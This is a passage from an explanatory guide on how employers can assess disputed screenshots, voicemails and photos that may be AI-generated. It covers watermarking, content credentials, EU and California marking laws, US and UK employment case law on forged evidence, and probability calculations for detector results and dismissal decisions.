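A photo can involve AI without being deceptive, as with photos that a phone has enhanced. An AI editor could add a watermark when Keller only brightens a genuine photo. Reyes could also use an AI editor to make a trivial change to a genuine photo of himself, then submit the watermarked copy as proof that Keller had faked it. In both cases the investigator needs the earliest version of the photo.

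Open-weight generators, which anyone can download and run, weaken the whole system. If a separate piece of code adds the watermark, the user can delete that code. Stable Signature is harder to avoid because it trains the generator itself to produce the mark, but a skilled user can retrain or replace that part of the model. A new rule requiring watermarks also wouldn't change the generators people have already downloaded.

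### Logs kept by AI companies

An AI company may log what each account requested and when, and what the system produced. It may also store a fingerprint of each output, a compact description that it can compare with a disputed file. A match could identify the account that produced a fake, which neither a signature nor a watermark normally does. In the Pikesville case, Darien's account with a voice-cloning site was part of the evidence against him.

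An employer usually can't get such logs without a court's help or the account holder's consent. It can ask Keller and Reyes to show their account histories, but users can often delete entries or open a second account. The company that kept the logs may have erased its copy too, and a program on a private computer sends no log to anyone. An empty history, like a phone without the disputed messages, is therefore very weak evidence of innocence.

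| | Signed record | Watermark | Company's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | In the file, sometimes with a copy online | In the picture, sound or wording | On the company's servers |
| After compression or cropping | Usually lost or broken | Often still detectable | Unchanged, but harder to match to the file |
| Who can check it | Anyone with suitable software | Anyone with access to the right detector | The company, or a court that orders it to answer |
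| What a positive result shows | Who signed the file, and that it hasn't changed since | That a particular AI system probably made or altered it | Which account made the file, and when |
| What it leaves open | Whether the scene was honest | Whether the change was deceptive, and who asked for it | Who was using the account |

Signed records are most useful to someone who still has the original of a genuine recording, while watermarks are more useful for catching a careless forger. An employer should check for both, since checking takes only minutes and a positive result can save weeks of argument.

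### Who signs and marks files now

Leica sold the first camera with Content Credentials in 2023, and Sony and Nikon have added them to some professional models. Phones matter more to employers, and Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, signs the photos that its camera app takes. But many employees use older phones or other brands, so an unsigned photo is still ordinary and shouldn't count against an employee's credibility. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, and it doesn't want unsigned files to become second-class evidence.

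Adoption is further along among AI companies. Massin names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as outside partners in Google's work on AI transparency. A voluntary EU code on marking AI output also asks signatories to combine several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part of the code for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image generators, and Resemble.ai, a voice-cloning company.

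Midjourney, xAI and ElevenLabs have not signed the code. They may still mark their output, and the law binds them if they offer their systems in the EU. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, companies that haven't signed will have to justify their own methods to regulators. Signing is a promise, and is little evidence of how well a company's marks survive when a picture is forwarded.

Some platforms, including LinkedIn and TikTok, read Content Credentials and use them to label posts. The label doesn't help an employer much if the copy the employer receives has lost those credentials.

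### The legal duty to mark AI output

The EU and California both require AI providers to mark what their systems produce, and both changed their rules in 2026. These are the main dates after the amendments:

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | The EU's marking duty begins for AI systems new to the market. California's AI Transparency Act takes effect. |
| September 30, 2026 | California's SB 1000 amends the act, with immediate effect. |
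| December 2, 2026 | The EU's marking duty extends to systems that were on the market before August 2. |
| January 1, 2027 | California's duties for large online platforms begin. |
| January 1, 2028 | California's duties for makers of cameras, phones and recorders begin. |

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to make sure that people can detect the mark. In guidelines dated July 20, 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains that a mark without a means of detection does not comply. It lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic signatures, logs and fingerprints as possible methods. Providers don't have to keep a complete history of each file.

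The detection duty should help employers because the tool must give a result that a person can understand. But for now, a provider may offer its own detector if no common standard exists, so an investigator who doesn't know which generator made a voicemail may have to try several detectors.

The marking duty originally applied to every provider from August 2, 2026. The European Union then amended the act to give providers of existing systems until December 2, 2026, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. A fake made with an older generator in October 2026 could therefore lawfully lack a mark, as could nearly everything made before August. The investigator should ask when the file was supposedly made before drawing conclusions from a missing mark.

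The act also has exceptions for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter the user's material. Article 50(4) separately requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, but someone framing a colleague is unlikely to comply.

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from January to August 2026. SB 1000 amended the act again less than two months after it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the act, which used to cover only AI generators with more than a million monthly users, now covers nearly any that is publicly available in California. The exceptions are some video games and, until 2029, systems designed mainly as assistive technology.

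Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible. The disclosure must give, directly or through a link, the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier for the content. SB 1000 also requires it to show whether the AI created or altered the content, which would help an investigator tell an invented photo from an edited one. Cropping, resizing and color changes don't count as alterations.

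The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". The detection rates after removal software suggest that this will be hard to achieve.

Providers must also offer a free tool that checks for these disclosures. The personnel department could upload Keller's photo and learn that a certain system made it at 11:40 p.m. on a Sunday. The tool generally can't reveal personal information it finds in the content, so the department wouldn't learn whose account it was, but the unique identifier might help a court request the right log. The provider may not keep personal information from the upload beyond what the law strictly requires, which should reassure an employer handling a sensitive complaint.

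The later dates come from California's AB 853, which required large platforms to detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute, starting in 2027. Makers of cameras, phones and recorders have duties for devices they first produce for sale from 2028 on. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* summarizes these duties as embedding hidden disclosures by default, with a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. Because SB 1000 rewrote much of the act, anyone relying on these dates should check the current text. Phones already in use are unaffected either way, so unsigned recordings will remain common for years.

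AB 853 also bars websites that host downloadable generators from distributing ones that don't comply. National Law Review notes that the ban covers sites offering a model's source code or weights to Californians. A forger can still use an old copy or a site that ignores California law.

### Why chat messages are mostly left out

C2PA's standard covers files such as images, videos, audio and documents, but it doesn't give individual text messages a signed record of who wrote them. California's marking requirement doesn't cover text.

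The EU's marking rule for AI output covers text, but the Commission's guidelines exclude very short output such as single words and image captions. A one-line threat is longer than those examples, so a chatbot that wrote one may well have to mark it. If the mark were metadata, it would disappear when someone copied the words into a chat app. A watermark in the choice of words would survive copying, but it needs a long text to work.

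A short text provides weak evidence of a watermark. Suppose that half the words in ordinary writing get a high score from the watermark's secret key, compared with 60% in watermarked writing. These percentages are invented, but any subtle watermark has the same problem. Of the roughly 60 words in Keller's five messages, about 36 would have high scores if a chatbot wrote them. About 8% of ordinary 60-word texts would reach 36 by chance, which is far too many to support a disciplinary finding. Fewer than one in a million ordinary 600-word emails would reach 360 by chance.

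The EU's separate duty to label AI-written text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the draft guidelines exclude private messages and internal documents.

Even perfect marking of AI text would not detect the renamed-contact trick, because the trick involves no AI. Keller's phone could also put a valid signature on the screenshot. A watermark would expose her only if she had used an image generator to draw the whole conversation, which would have been more work than renaming a contact.

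## What the law requires of an employer before it acts

An employer that refuses to spend a few minutes looking at a phone may dismiss the wrong person. In the United States, whether that person has a legal claim depends largely on why the accuser lied. The leading case on forged messages at work is the Second Circuit's *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service, Inc.* (2016).

### Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service

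Andrea Vasquez joined Empress as an emergency medical technician in July 2013. According to her complaint, a dispatcher named Tyrell Gray kept asking her out and touching her. Around midnight on January 8, 2014, while she was on an ambulance shift, he sent her a photo of his penis. She didn't reply. When her shift ended she told a supervisor, who asked her to write a formal complaint on an office computer. Gray came in, saw her crying and typing, and asked whether she was reporting him.

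Gray then asked another technician to tell managers that Gray and Vasquez were a couple, but the technician refused. Gray had been exchanging consensual sexual messages with someone else. He altered that conversation on his iPhone to look as if it were with Vasquez, and gave managers printed screenshots. The opinion doesn't describe how he did it, though renaming a contact might have been enough.

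Vasquez offered to show her phone to the managers who took her complaint, and they declined. Later that morning she met a committee made up of the company's owner, a human resources employee and her union representative. The human resources employee told her that the company knew the truth and had a "racy" photo she had sent to Gray. Vasquez denied it and asked to see the photo, which by her account showed only a small part of a face, but the human resources employee refused. She offered her phone again, and the committee also declined. Empress fired her for sexual harassment.

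She sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, which also forbids employers to retaliate against people who complain about it. Her claim was difficult because the managers who fired her had no apparent wish to punish her for complaining. Gray did, but he had no authority over her job. Under the "cat's paw" theory, an employer can be liable for a decision that a biased employee caused it to make. The Supreme Court had accepted this theory for biased supervisors in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), but left open whether it covered co-workers.

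The Second Circuit held that an employer can be liable for acting on a co-worker's retaliatory lie if the employer's own negligence allowed the co-worker's plan to succeed. It relied on agency law, the rules on when one person is legally responsible for another's acts. Those rules already make an employer liable when it knows, or should know, that one worker is harassing another and fails to stop it. The judges saw no reason to treat a retaliatory lie differently.

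The judges also found plenty in the complaint to suggest negligence, and an employer needs no forensic training to notice such things. Gray had just learned that Vasquez was reporting him, which gave him an obvious reason to lie. If his story was true, she had gone from eagerly trading explicit messages to reporting them as harassment within six hours. He also had printed copies ready that same morning. The judges pointed out in a footnote that Gray's correspondent was apparently asleep at 12:03 a.m., when Vasquez was at work, though they did not rely on this.

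The trial court had dismissed the lawsuit before either side gathered evidence, so the appeals court had to assume that everything in the complaint was true. It decided only that a jury could find Empress negligent, not that Gray had forged anything, and sent the case back.

Under the same ruling, an employer that relies on a false report in good faith and without negligence is not liable under the cat's paw theory, even if the accuser had an unlawful motive. Liability under Title VII depends on the employer's own motive, and an employer that was careful but deceived has not adopted the accuser's. In the court's words, it can still "just get it wrong" without being liable. If Empress had examined both phones and listened to Vasquez but still believed a skillful forgery, Vasquez would probably have had no claim, despite being innocent.

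Better forgeries should therefore make this defense easier to prove, up to a point. But now that most people know how easy it is to fake a screenshot, an employer that accepts one without asking to see the phone has less excuse than Empress had in 2014.

An employer that carelessly believes an accuser's lie violates Title VII only if the accuser had a discriminatory or retaliatory motive for lying. If Keller forged the threat because she wanted Reyes's job, he could not rely on *Vasquez*. The Second Circuit noted that an employer might still be liable for ordinary negligence under state law, but did not decide when.

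### Where Vasquez applies

*Vasquez* binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, had adopted the same negligence rule in 2014. The law firm Mintz (2017) reported that by January 2017 trial courts in Pennsylvania and Illinois had also applied the theory to co-workers, while one in Tennessee had declined to.

*Menaker v. Hofstra University* (2019) extended the Second Circuit's rule. Jeffrey Menaker, a tennis coach, alleged that a player's father had threatened him with trouble unless he increased her scholarship. The player's lawyer then sent the university a letter accusing him of sexual harassment. Menaker said he gave the university his messages with her, showed that the dates in the letter were wrong and named students who could help. The university interviewed none of those students and fired him in September 2016.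 He also alleged that the athletics director knew one accusation was false and considered the complaint a ploy.

The court, again assuming the allegations were true, held that the player's motive could count against the university even though she was a student, because the university had a high degree of control over her and a jury could find it negligent. The court also reasoned that accusing Menaker of sexual misconduct, rather than some other kind, suggested that his sex was part of her motive. This reasoning makes a Title VII claim much easier for a man falsely accused of sexual harassment, a situation that few cases had addressed, according to *How to win a Title VII case involving false sexual harassment allegations* (2019). It would do little to help Reyes, because nothing in Keller's screenshot is sexual.

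Other courts may not accept *Menaker*'s approach to people outside the workforce. In *Bivens v. Zep Inc.*, a 2025 case about harassment by a client, the Sixth Circuit required proof that the employer wanted the harassment or was substantially certain it would occur. Bloomberg Government's *Employer Liability for Clients' Harassment Approaches High Court* reports that this broke with up to ten other federal appeals courts, which require only negligence. A court that follows *Bivens* might also refuse to hold an employer liable for negligently believing a customer's forged recording.

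### When an honest mistake is a defense

Employees rarely have direct proof of a biased motive, so courts usually proceed in three steps. The employee points to circumstances that suggest bias, the employer gives a lawful reason for its decision, and the employee then has to show that this reason is a pretext, or cover story. At the last step, the employer can rely on the honest-belief rule, under which a reason it sincerely held is not a pretext merely because it was mistaken.

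In *Ray Forrester v. Rauland-Borg Corporation* (Posner, 2006), a man fired after a colleague accused him of sexual harassment argued that the company's investigation was shoddy. Judge Posner replied that the question was whether the company's stated reason was its true reason, not whether it was correct. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, also requires the employer to have reasonably relied on particular facts it had at the time, as Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Employers, you don't need to be right* (2025) explains. In the case the post discusses, a manufacturer had fired a man it believed had spray-painted graffiti on roof trusses. The court accepted that belief even though the investigation could have been more thorough.

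A later Sixth Circuit case involved the kind of dispute that a forged voicemail could start. A flight attendant reported that a colleague had told her, "I will take you down." The colleague denied it, and the captain thought the colleague had behaved professionally, but a manager said she had admitted the remark soon afterward. A committee that didn't know either woman's race decided she had made a threat, and the airline barred her from lead flight attendant duties for three years. She sued for race discrimination and lost. According to The Employer Handbook's *Fasten Your Seatbelts* (2026), the court didn't need to decide what she had said, because the airline honestly believed she had made the threat.

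Critics of the rule object that it ends cases before a jury can hear them. *Death of a Rule* (2016) called it "lethal" and predicted that the Seventh Circuit, which had done much to create it, was about to abandon it. But employers are still winning with it. A construction worker who had complained of harassment kept turning down other assignments, and in February 2026 the Sixth Circuit accepted that his employer honestly believed he no longer wanted his job (*When Enough Is Enough* (2026)).

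The honest-belief rule protects an employer only against claims about its own decision-makers' motives. In a cat's paw case, the court looks at the motives of the person who influenced them. The same employer can therefore win on one claim and lose on the other, as happened in Bloomekatz (2025), in *Gray v. State Farm Mutual Auto. Ins. Co*. (Monica Gray is unrelated to the dispatcher in *Vasquez*.)

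Monica Gray had helped a disabled colleague at State Farm keep an exemption from overtime, against the wishes of the colleague's supervisor, Joe Kyle. When Kyle filled in for Gray's supervisor, he compared her timesheets with her computer activity and reported three discrepancies. He also told human resources, wrongly, that she had already been warned about this. The company looked further, found seven occasions when she had recorded a return time from lunch that was earlier than her re-entry to the building, and fired her.

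The court rejected Gray's direct claim because the decision-makers had good reason to think she had falsified her time. But it let the cat's paw claim go to a jury. Kyle knew that another employee's timesheets had very similar gaps, yet he had only coached that employee informally. Gray had told the company that Kyle was singling her out, and nobody looked into it. Judge Readler dissented because he thought that Gray had never properly argued the cat's paw theory and that the company had overwhelming evidence of misconduct.

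The court amended its opinion in November 2025 to say that it was not laying down "a bright-line rule", according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025). An investigation protects the employer if it uncovers an unrelated reason for dismissal that the supervisor could not have foreseen, but not if it merely confirms the supervisor's selective report. *Gray v State Farm Was Amended to Clarify Cat's Paw Theory* (2026) quotes the court's example, in which five employees break the same rule and a supervisor reports only one of them because of that person's race. The report is accurate, so any investigation of that employee will confirm it.

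Proving that a recording is genuine may not be enough. If a supervisor hands over a real recording of Reyes swearing at a customer, the employer should ask whether the supervisor has ignored the same behavior from others.

The employer's liability also depends on whether the forger is a supervisor or a co-worker. *Vasquez* requires negligence when the forger is a co-worker, because co-workers do not normally act for the employer. Supervisors do, and under *Staub* the employee has to show that the supervisor's biased act was intended to cause the dismissal and did cause it. An employer that carefully examined a forged voicemail and was fooled might therefore still be liable if a supervisor forged it, but would have a defense if a co-worker did.

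The bias can also come from the investigators. *Byrnes v. St. Catherine Hospital* (Matheson, 2025) describes a Kansas surgeon, Matthew Byrnes, who reported that another doctor was sexually harassing nurses. Five months later, the state medical board received an anonymous complaint accusing Byrnes of endangering patients. Many people at the hospital assumed that the doctor he had reported was behind it. Two senior officials spent a day interviewing colleagues, including that doctor with his lawyer present, but never interviewed Byrnes. The hospital later said it fired him partly because nurses couldn't reach him when he was on call, but the investigators had not interviewed any nurses either.

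Judge Matheson called the failure to interview Byrnes the "most glaring deficiency" and wrote that the hospital's excuses were unconvincing. A jury could infer from such a one-sided inquiry that the investigators were retaliating. The executives who made the decision had relied on the investigators' report without hearing from Byrnes, so the court allowed his claim to proceed.

The same court had held in 2023 that a flawed investigation alone did not prove age discrimination (Cáceres-Boneau, 2023, *Investigatory Errors Ruled Insufficient to Establish Pretext for ADEA Claim*). The decisions are compatible. Many errors are innocent, but an investigator who collects only evidence against an employee who recently complained gives a jury reason to suspect the motive. If Reyes had recently complained of discrimination, an employer that tested Reyes's recordings for signs of AI but accepted Keller's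 untested would invite the same suspicion.

### At-will employment and just cause

All these cases depend on a motive that the law forbids. Without one, a private US employee usually has very little protection. In every state except Montana, employment is at will by default, so the employer can end it at any time, for any reason the law doesn't prohibit or for no reason. A company could fire Reyes over Keller's screenshot without looking at either phone, letting him answer, or even believing the screenshot.

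Most of the exceptions would not help Reyes. Many states forbid dismissals that violate public policy, such as firing someone for jury service. Some treat a promise in an employee handbook as part of the contract. An employer that tells others Reyes made threats may face a defamation claim, though most states protect good-faith statements to people who need to know.

At-will status doesn't excuse discrimination or retaliation. Byrnes could still sue for retaliation even though his contract let either side end it for any reason on 90 days' notice and the hospital's letter said it was dismissing him "without cause".

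Promised procedures can matter in such a lawsuit even when they don't create a contract. Hofstra's written policy required the investigator to interview potential witnesses, let the accused respond in writing and produce a written decision. Menaker said he got none of this. The university argued that the policy didn't apply because it had fired him for "unprofessional conduct" rather than harassment. The Second Circuit rejected this argument. It held that ignoring promised procedures can suggest bias, and that outside pressure on a university over men's sexual misconduct can suggest that the bias concerned sex. An employer that promises to check disputed recordings and then skips the check may therefore be worse off in court than one that promised nothing, which could unfortunately discourage employers from making such promises.

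Union contracts cover only a little over a tenth of US employees, but they usually offer much stronger protection. Most require just cause for discipline. If Reyes had such a contract, his union could challenge the dismissal before an arbitrator, and the employer would have to prove its case. Many arbitrators draw on seven questions that the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty set out in the 1960s. They include whether the employer investigated before imposing the penalty, whether the investigation was fair, whether it produced substantial evidence, and whether the employer had treated other employees the same way.

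An honest mistake is therefore a much weaker defense in arbitration than in a discrimination lawsuit. The arbitrator normally decides whether Reyes sent the messages, and can reinstate him if the employer hasn't proved that he did. The union can also ask for information it needs to pursue the grievance, which should often include the original file. *NLRB v. J. Weingarten* (1975) lets a union-represented employee insist on a representative at an interview that might reasonably lead to discipline. But Vasquez had a union representative at the meeting where Empress fired her, and Empress still didn't let her see the photo.

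### Government employers and a contested recording

Many public employees have a similar right to keep their jobs unless there is good cause to dismiss them. That right entitles them under the Constitution to the notice and brief hearing that *Loudermill* requires before dismissal. The Supreme Court kept this first hearing simple partly because Ohio law gave Loudermill a full one afterward. If the later hearing is slow or limited, the first one has to be more thorough. The Court also suggested that an employer worried about keeping someone at work could suspend them with pay.

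Probationary employees and others without job protection usually have no right to this hearing. But if the government publicly accuses them of something like dishonesty when it fires them, they may be entitled to a hearing to clear their names, provided they deny the accusation.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) helps show how much procedure a disputed recording needs. The Supreme Court decided that the government did not owe George Eldridge a hearing before it stopped his disability benefits. One reason was that such decisions usually rested on routine medical reports, so the risk of error was fairly low. The Court contrasted them with welfare decisions, which more often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth.

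Suppose that Reyes is a tenured school district employee and that the threatening voicemail is the main evidence against him. Applying the three factors:

- **The private interest.** Reyes could lose his income and his reputation. If his job requires a license, he could lose his whole career. This interest is stronger than Eldridge's, because a finding that he threatened a colleague would follow him to other employers.
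- **The risk of error, and the value of more safeguards.** A colleague who recognizes his voice could easily be wrong about a clone. Giving Reyes a copy of the file costs almost nothing and might let him identify the meeting from which someone took his words. Asking Keller for the original is also cheap. A forensic examination is more expensive and may be inconclusive, so its value depends on the recording.
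- **The government's interest.** The district has to protect Keller and keep the school running, and it has a limited budget. Paid leave would meet most of the urgent need for safety while it checks the file.

On this reasoning, the district can remove Reyes from the building immediately, but should give him the file and time to examine it before dismissing him. If the recording is nearly all the evidence, the district should also have an expert examine it before deciding, or promise a prompt hearing afterward at which Reyes can call his own expert. This reasoning applies *Mathews* to new facts, and a court might give more weight to the cost.

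*Gilbert v. Homar* (1997) supports treating an unverified recording with caution. A state university suspended a police officer without pay or a hearing after he was arrested and charged with a drug felony. The Supreme Court allowed this because the arrest and charge came from independent officials and gave some assurance that the suspension was justified. A voicemail from a colleague gives no such assurance. The employer would have it if the police had traced the call to Reyes's phone and charged him.

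### The British test

British law protects most employees against unfair dismissal even if the employer had no discriminatory motive. The usual test in misconduct cases comes from *British Home Stores v. Burchell* (1978), in which the company suspected a shop worker of joining in dishonest staff purchases. A tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, whether it had reasonable grounds for that belief, and whether it had investigated as much as was reasonable in the circumstances.

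The *Burchell* test resembles the Sixth Circuit's honest-belief rule, but a careless investigation can make a dismissal unfair in itself in Britain, whereas in the United States it is mainly evidence of some other wrong, such as discrimination. If Vasquez's account is accurate, Empress refused to look at the only phone that could contradict the screenshots, so it could hardly have passed the *Burchell* test.

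Vasquez, though, had worked there for only about six months. British employees have generally needed two years' service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, a period due to fall to six months on January 1, 2027. She would have needed no minimum service to claim that Empress had punished her for complaining of harassment.

The tribunal asks whether a reasonable employer could have investigated and decided as this one did, not whether Reyes sent the messages. The more the employee stands to lose, the more careful the investigation has to be. In *Salford Royal NHS Foundation Trust v. Roldan* (2010), a hospital had dismissed a nurse for mistreating a patient, largely on one colleague's word, and dismissal threatened her right to stay in the country. The Court of Appeal said that an employer with two conflicting accounts doesn't have to believe either, and can find the case unproven without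 calling the accuser a liar. This would be a sensible result for Keller and Reyes if both phones were unavailable.

The Acas code of practice sets out what a fair disciplinary procedure should include. The employer should tell the employee in writing about the alleged misconduct and its possible consequences, normally with copies of any written evidence. At the meeting, the employee should be able to answer the allegations, ask questions, present evidence and call relevant witnesses. The employee may bring a colleague or union representative and should be able to appeal. Where practicable, different people should conduct the investigation and the disciplinary hearing.

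Breaking the code isn't unlawful in itself, but tribunals take it into account and can adjust compensation. The code's reference to written evidence is a weakness when the evidence is a voicemail, because Reyes needs the audio file and not just a transcript. The right of appeal is also useful because forensic work takes time. The employer has to consider an expert's report that arrives during the appeal, even if it acted reasonably on what it knew earlier.

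Britain also has a narrower counterpart to cat's paw liability. In *Royal Mail Group v. Jhuti* (2019), a manager invented poor performance to get rid of a woman who had reported wrongdoing, and another manager dismissed her in good faith. The Supreme Court treated the first manager's hidden motive as the real reason for the dismissal. Its reasoning concerned people above the employee, so it would probably not cover a forgery by a colleague like Keller.

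### The duty to act on the complaint

Even so, an employer can't leave a complaint alone until it has certain proof. Under Title VII, an employer is liable for harassment by a co-worker if it was negligent, for example if it knew about the harassment and failed to take appropriate action. The harassment has to be severe or pervasive and connected to a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Keller's five messages might not meet that test, but an employer that has seen a threat also has workplace safety duties.

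In *Bentley v. AutoZoners, LLC* (2019), a case brought under Connecticut's equivalent law, the Second Circuit was satisfied with the employer's response. Rachel Bentley worked at an auto parts store, where a shift manager, Manny Valentin, repeatedly said that women were lazy. On August 14, 2014, she described his remarks to Nuno Antunes, from human resources. Antunes immediately had the store stop scheduling her with Valentin. He then interviewed Valentin and other employees, and asked Bentley and another witness follow-up questions. About five weeks after the first interview, the company fired Valentin for his remarks and Bentley for an extremely crude remark that she admitted making to him.

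Bentley argued that AutoZone had known about the problem for months. She testified that she had texted Antunes after each of several sexist remarks and remembered standing on the sales floor when she sent the first text. She had since disposed of her phone, but the company had retrieved her texts from Antunes's phone, and none mentioned sexist remarks. She withdrew that part of her testimony and said she had called him instead, which contradicted her signed statement from 2014. Her claim failed without proof that AutoZone had known earlier. The employer's copy of the messages was decisive, so an employer should preserve its own records as soon as someone complains.

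Separating shifts is also a good model when the evidence is in doubt. AutoZone did it on the day Bentley gave her statement, before deciding whom to believe. Keller's employer can do the same without deciding whether her screenshot is real. It should be careful about which employee it moves, because giving Keller a worse shift or lower pay could count as retaliation.

Courts don't treat every delay as negligence. In May 2026 a Seventh Circuit panel ruled for a tortilla manufacturer whose employee said it had been slow to act after a male colleague touched her inappropriately (Hoff, 2026, *7th Circ. Backs Tortilla Co.'s Defeat Of Harassment Suit*). The panel was divided, which suggests that employers can't count on such leniency.

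Retaliation cases are hardest when the employer decides that the complainant made up the evidence. Fisher Phillips' *That's My Story and I'm Sticking to It* (2018) describes *EEOC v. HP Pelzer Automotive Systems*, in which a company fired a woman for what it called a false harassment complaint, though she maintained it was true. A federal court in Tennessee refused to apply the honest-belief rule before trial because it could not judge whether the company's belief was reasonable without deciding who was credible, a question for the jury. But Fisher Phillips also reports that in *Villa v. CavaMezze Grill*, the Fourth Circuit ruled for an employer that honestly believed an employee had fabricated a report about the harassment of other women.

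Britain's Equality Act, by contrast, protects someone who complains of discrimination unless the allegation was both false and made in bad faith, so the employer's sincere belief that Keller lied would not by itself remove her protection.

These cases make it risky to discipline Keller just because a detector flagged her screenshot or Reyes's phone had no trace of the messages. Either result might justify finding her complaint unproven. Firing her for forgery requires evidence that she forged the screenshot, such as a renamed contact on her phone. The employer also has to give her the same chance it gave Reyes to see and answer the evidence against her.

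## How sure an employer should be, and what errors cost

Suppose Keller hands in the threatening voicemail and a detector flags it as synthetic. The employer could clear Reyes, accuse Keller of forgery or keep investigating. Its choice should depend on how likely the voicemail is to be fake, given the flag, and how much harm each possible mistake would do. A short calculation can combine the two, though most of its numbers have to be estimates.

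### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a detector flags 90% of synthetic voicemails and 10% of genuine ones. It is nine times as likely to flag a synthetic voicemail as a genuine one, so the likelihood ratio is 9. A flagged voicemail is 90% likely to be fake only if half of the voicemails in such disputes are fake to begin with. The table shows the results for 1,000 voicemails when fakes are rarer than that.

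| | If 2% are synthetic | If 20% are synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voicemails that the detector flags | 18 of 20 | 180 of 200 |
| Genuine voicemails that the detector flags | 98 of 980 | 80 of 800 |
| Chance that a flagged voicemail is synthetic | 16% | 69% |
| Chance that an unflagged voicemail is synthetic | 0.2% | 2.7% |

In the 2% column, false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than five to one because genuine voicemails are so much more common than fakes.

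The calculation is quicker with odds. If 2% of voicemails are synthetic, the odds that a particular one is synthetic are 2 to 98. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives 18 to 98, or 16%. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva use the same rule in the form of an equation, where *p* is the starting probability and *L* is the likelihood ratio:

new probability = *Lp* / (*Lp* + 1 − *p*)

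For example, a detector that correctly classifies 99% of synthetic items and 99% of genuine ones would have a likelihood ratio of about 99. If 2% of voicemails were fake, a voicemail it flagged would still be only 67% likely to be fake.

Nobody knows the right starting probability that workplace evidence is fake, but an employer can use a range and adjust it for the facts of the case. The starting probability should go up if Keller refuses to let anyone hear the voicemail on her phone, and down if the phone company still has the voicemail on its server. Each fact should count only once. If an employer starts at 20% because Reyes has named the meeting where someone could have copied his voice, it shouldn't count that fact again after running the detector.

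The likelihood ratio is uncertain too. Detectors make more errors on compressed or re-recorded files, which brings the ratio closer to 1, and at 1 a flag is no evidence that a file is synthetic.

This detector's flag makes the voicemail at least 80% likely to be fake only if the probability was already at least 31% before the employer ran the detector. An employer that had no reason to put it that high shouldn't conclude from the flag alone that the voicemail is fake.

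### When a second piece of evidence helps

The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. If a second, independent check also points to a fake with a likelihood ratio of 9, the combined ratio is 81. That raises a starting probability of 2% to 62%, and one of 20% to 95%.

Two checks are independent in this sense if the second is no more likely to misclassify a genuine voicemail that the first got wrong than any other genuine voicemail, and the same holds for fakes. Two similar detectors usually aren't independent. If both were trained on the same recordings, both may misclassify noise removal as voice cloning, and both would then flag a genuine voicemail that Keller's phone had cleaned up. In the extreme case, where the second detector is a copy of the first under another brand name, its agreement adds no information, so the probability stays at 16% instead of rising to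 62%.

Real detectors fall in between. Ali ran 2,000 real pictures through three free image detectors. At least two detectors flagged 33 of the pictures, compared with about 19 expected if the detectors' errors had been independent.

Nearly all the agreement came from the same pair of detectors. Multiplying their separate likelihood ratios gives about 73, but the actual ratio when both flagged a picture was about 42. That is still strong evidence, at least for pictures like the ones Ali used. An employer would be mistaken to multiply the ratios without knowing how much the tools overlap.

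A different kind of evidence is more likely to be independent. A phone company's record of whether Reyes's number called Keller that night doesn't depend on how the voicemail sounds. If two colleagues discussed the voicemail before an investigator asked them whether it sounds like Reyes, their answers should count as little more than one. Ali cites a Scottish rule that one witness is not enough to prove a crucial fact in a criminal case without a second independent source. Employers have no such duty, but the rule is a sensible model for a dismissal that would otherwise rest on a single file.

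A detector's failure to flag an item is also evidence. With the illustrative detector, it lowers the odds of a fake by a factor of nine, which exactly cancels one independent flag. An employer that tries detectors until one flags the voicemail, and then reports only that result, will badly overstate the odds of a fake. Five independent detectors of this quality would produce at least one false flag on 41% of genuine voicemails.

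### Why a genuine item may not prove misconduct

Reyes may not have committed misconduct even if the five text messages are real. Suppose the employer thinks it 90% likely that someone sent them from his phone. If they came from his phone, it puts the chance that Reyes wrote them at 85%. If he wrote them, it puts the chance that he meant them as abuse, and wasn't, say, quoting a film he and Keller had both seen, at 95%. The chance that he sent Keller abusive messages is then 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 73%.

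Now suppose a forensic examiner proves that the messages came from his phone. The first figure rises to 100%, but the final one rises only to 81%, because the examiner has shown nothing about who was holding the phone or what the words meant. To be more certain, the employer should interview people about that evening instead of paying for another test of the file.

These figures leave out any other evidence against Reyes, such as a threat he made in person.

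### The threshold for dismissal

How sure an employer should be of misconduct before dismissing someone depends on the harm each kind of error would do. Let *p* be the probability that Reyes committed the misconduct, *W* the harm from a wrongful finding and *M* the harm from missed misconduct.

1. If the employer dismisses Reyes, it makes an error only if he is innocent. The expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*.
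2. If the employer doesn't dismiss him, it makes an error only if he did it. The expected cost is *p* × *M*.
3. Dismissal has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than *p* × *M*, which is the same as saying that *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*).

Only the ratio between the two costs matters, so the employer doesn't have to express either in dollars.

| Cost of a wrongful finding compared with missed misconduct | Probability needed |
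|---|---|
| One quarter as high | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Four times as high | 80% |
| Ten times as high | 91% |

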